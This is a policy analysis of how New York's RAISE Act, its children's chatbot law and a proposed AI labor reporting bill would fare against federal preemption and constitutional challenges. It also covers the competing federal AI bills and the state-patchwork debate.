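A challenger's chances would differ for the RAISE Act, the chatbot law for children, and the AI Labor Information Act. The last is an employer reporting bill that Hochul had probably not signed by early December.

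| Route | RAISE Act | Children's chatbot law | AI Labor Information Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| An act of Congress like the June 2026 draft | Probably falls for three years | Probably survives | Survives |
| Dormant Commerce Clause | Probably survives | Probably survives | Probably survives, if limited to New York jobs |
| First Amendment | Incident reports survive; risk assessments are less certain | Bans on flattery and opinions could fall | Probably survives |

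An act of Congress could override New York's rules. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Under the draft, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

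The RAISE Act would almost certainly count as regulating AI development, because a company becomes subject to it by training large models. The chatbot law regulates how a finished product treats children. A company could argue that it has to train its model differently to stop it from flattering them, but by that reasoning nearly every rule on AI products would regulate development. The employer bill only requires businesses to report what happened to their workers.

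**The dormant Commerce Clause.** The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between states. Courts have inferred that states may not interfere with that commerce too much, even when Congress has not acted, and this inferred limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts usually strike down state laws that favor local companies over out-of-state ones. A challenger might call the RAISE Act's exemptions for academic research and the state's Empire AI consortium favoritism, but the exempted institutions don't compete with OpenAI to sell chatbots.

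A court can still strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Supreme Court set that test in 1970, when it struck down an Arizona order that would have made a grower pack its cantaloupes inside the state. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has used the same reasoning against state AI bills, including the RAISE Act, arguing that they are unlikely to make anyone much safer.

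Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment and that, according to the court's 2023 decision on California pork, such judgments usually belong to voters and legislators. He seems right about the likely result, though he understates the strength of the older test, which six of the nine justices in the pork case preserved. In the 1970 decision, the court also distinguished Arizona's packing rule from safety laws, which helps the RAISE Act and the chatbot law.

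The employer bill is weaker on this point because the estimates it requires aren't limited to jobs in New York. A company with 60 employees in Albany and 20,000 in Texas could object to reporting its Texas layoffs to New York, unless the Labor Department's forms excluded them.

**The First Amendment** gives some protection against being forced to speak. Courts generally let a state require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, and the date and description of a safety incident clearly qualify. A developer's view of whether its model could contribute to 50 deaths is closer to an opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. New York's courts don't have to follow that decision, but developers would cite it.

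A newer case, an October lawsuit against California's required warnings on social media, may provide another clue (Bilyk, 2026, *No 1st Amend exception for CA*).

The chatbot law has a different problem, because it forbids certain kinds of speech. Courts can also strike down a law that is too vague about what it prohibits, and they are stricter about vagueness when the law affects speech. The attorney general could reduce that risk by defining "flattery" before anyone sues. A court could also reject some of the bans and leave the rest in force.

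Employers already give the government figures on wages, injuries and layoffs, so another reporting requirement would be hard to challenge as forced speech. Attributing job losses to AI takes judgment, but much less than forecasting catastrophe.

Companies can bring all the constitutional claims without the task force's help. In December 2025, Bullock knew of no company that had sued to have the most prominent state AI laws declared preempted, which he found telling.

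### The bills in Congress

Supporters of preemption have had little success in Congress. The Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill in mid-2025. The June 2026 draft, known as the Great American AI Act, offered more in return. It combined the three-year freeze with twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it.

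By December the leading proposals had dropped the idea of overriding state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
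| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, even for models used only inside a company |
| Republican support | None formally | None | Maloy |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI systems that do AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions. Most of the act would take effect after 18 months, but emergency powers to halt a model would start sooner.

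All three would set a minimum that states could exceed. New York could keep its 72-hour deadline for incident reports even if a federal law allowed 15 days. A federal regulator could also block a dangerous model, which New York cannot do.

In June, Trahan co-wrote the draft that would have frozen state laws, but by December she was sponsoring a bill that leaves the stronger ones in place. Obernolte, who helped lead the original FRONTIER Act, was not a sponsor of the revised version, though Trahan said they were still talking.

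None of the three is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Democrats will then control Congress, which makes a broad override of state laws less likely. Trump could still veto a bill that lacks an override, so New York's laws may stay in force mainly because neither party can enact the federal law it wants.

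### The patchwork argument

The White House argues that 50 sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for startups, and slow the country down in its race with China. An official told Spangler in September that the "most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". This is a reasonable complaint about democracy as well as cost, because a New York rule that changes how a company builds its models will also affect Texans, who don't elect New York's legislature.

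S&P Global reports that states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024. But that total is a poor measure of the burden on companies, since no company has to follow all 145 and many of the duties overlap. Bryan McGowan of the consulting firm KPMG told S&P Global that most large companies build one program around recognized standards instead of tailoring it to each state. KPMG had barely changed the framework it introduced in 2023, despite thousands of proposed rule changes. KPMG sells this advice, so its account may be slightly too optimistic.

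Suppose a developer spends $400,000 a year on one safety program that meets the strictest state's law, plus $50,000 on paperwork for each state with its own law. Complying in three states would cost $550,000 a year, and complying in all 50 would cost $2.9 million. For a developer just over the RAISE Act's $500 million revenue threshold, even the higher figure is about 0.6% of revenue. A startup could not afford that much, but startups are exempt from most of the Act's duties.

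The argument is stronger against chatbot laws, because New York's applies to small companies too and states are choosing different methods. A startup with a homework app may need age checks or a restricted version for New York and an independent audit for California.

### Has Washington abdicated?

Hochul argues that states have to act because the federal government won't. She had a good case when she accused Trump of an "abdication of responsibility" on 21 September. Congress had passed no frontier safety law, and Trump's order was designed to remove state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Three days later, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to create a comprehensive framework immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

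The accord that Trump and AI executives signed on 29 September did not address her complaint. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes its terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

By December, Washington was doing more than Hochul's phrase suggests. A White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, which New York does not require. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval rule would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. But these demands had no statute behind them, so a later White House could easily drop them.

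### What evidence could settle

Compliance costs are the easiest part of the dispute to test. Large developers have been following California's law since January 2026, and New York's takes effect a year later. If developers reported the cost of complying with each law separately, the extra expense of New York's would show how much a patchwork of state laws adds. A combined figure would not show this, because it would include safety work that a single national law might also require.

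Researchers could check whether companies release models later in New York, or with fewer features for adults, than in states without similar laws. They could compare release dates before and after 1 January 2027, but would need to look for delays in New York alone, since a company may postpone a launch everywhere for technical reasons. Counting developers that leave New York would be less useful, because moving to Texas would not exempt their products from New York's laws.

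Hochul's claim depends partly on whether New York learns of dangers that federal officials would otherwise miss. DIGIT could check this by comparing the incident reports it receives with what developers had already told federal officials. The individual reports are confidential, so DIGIT would have to publish the result itself. Its first annual report isn't due until January 2028, and Congress could easily vote on preemption before then.
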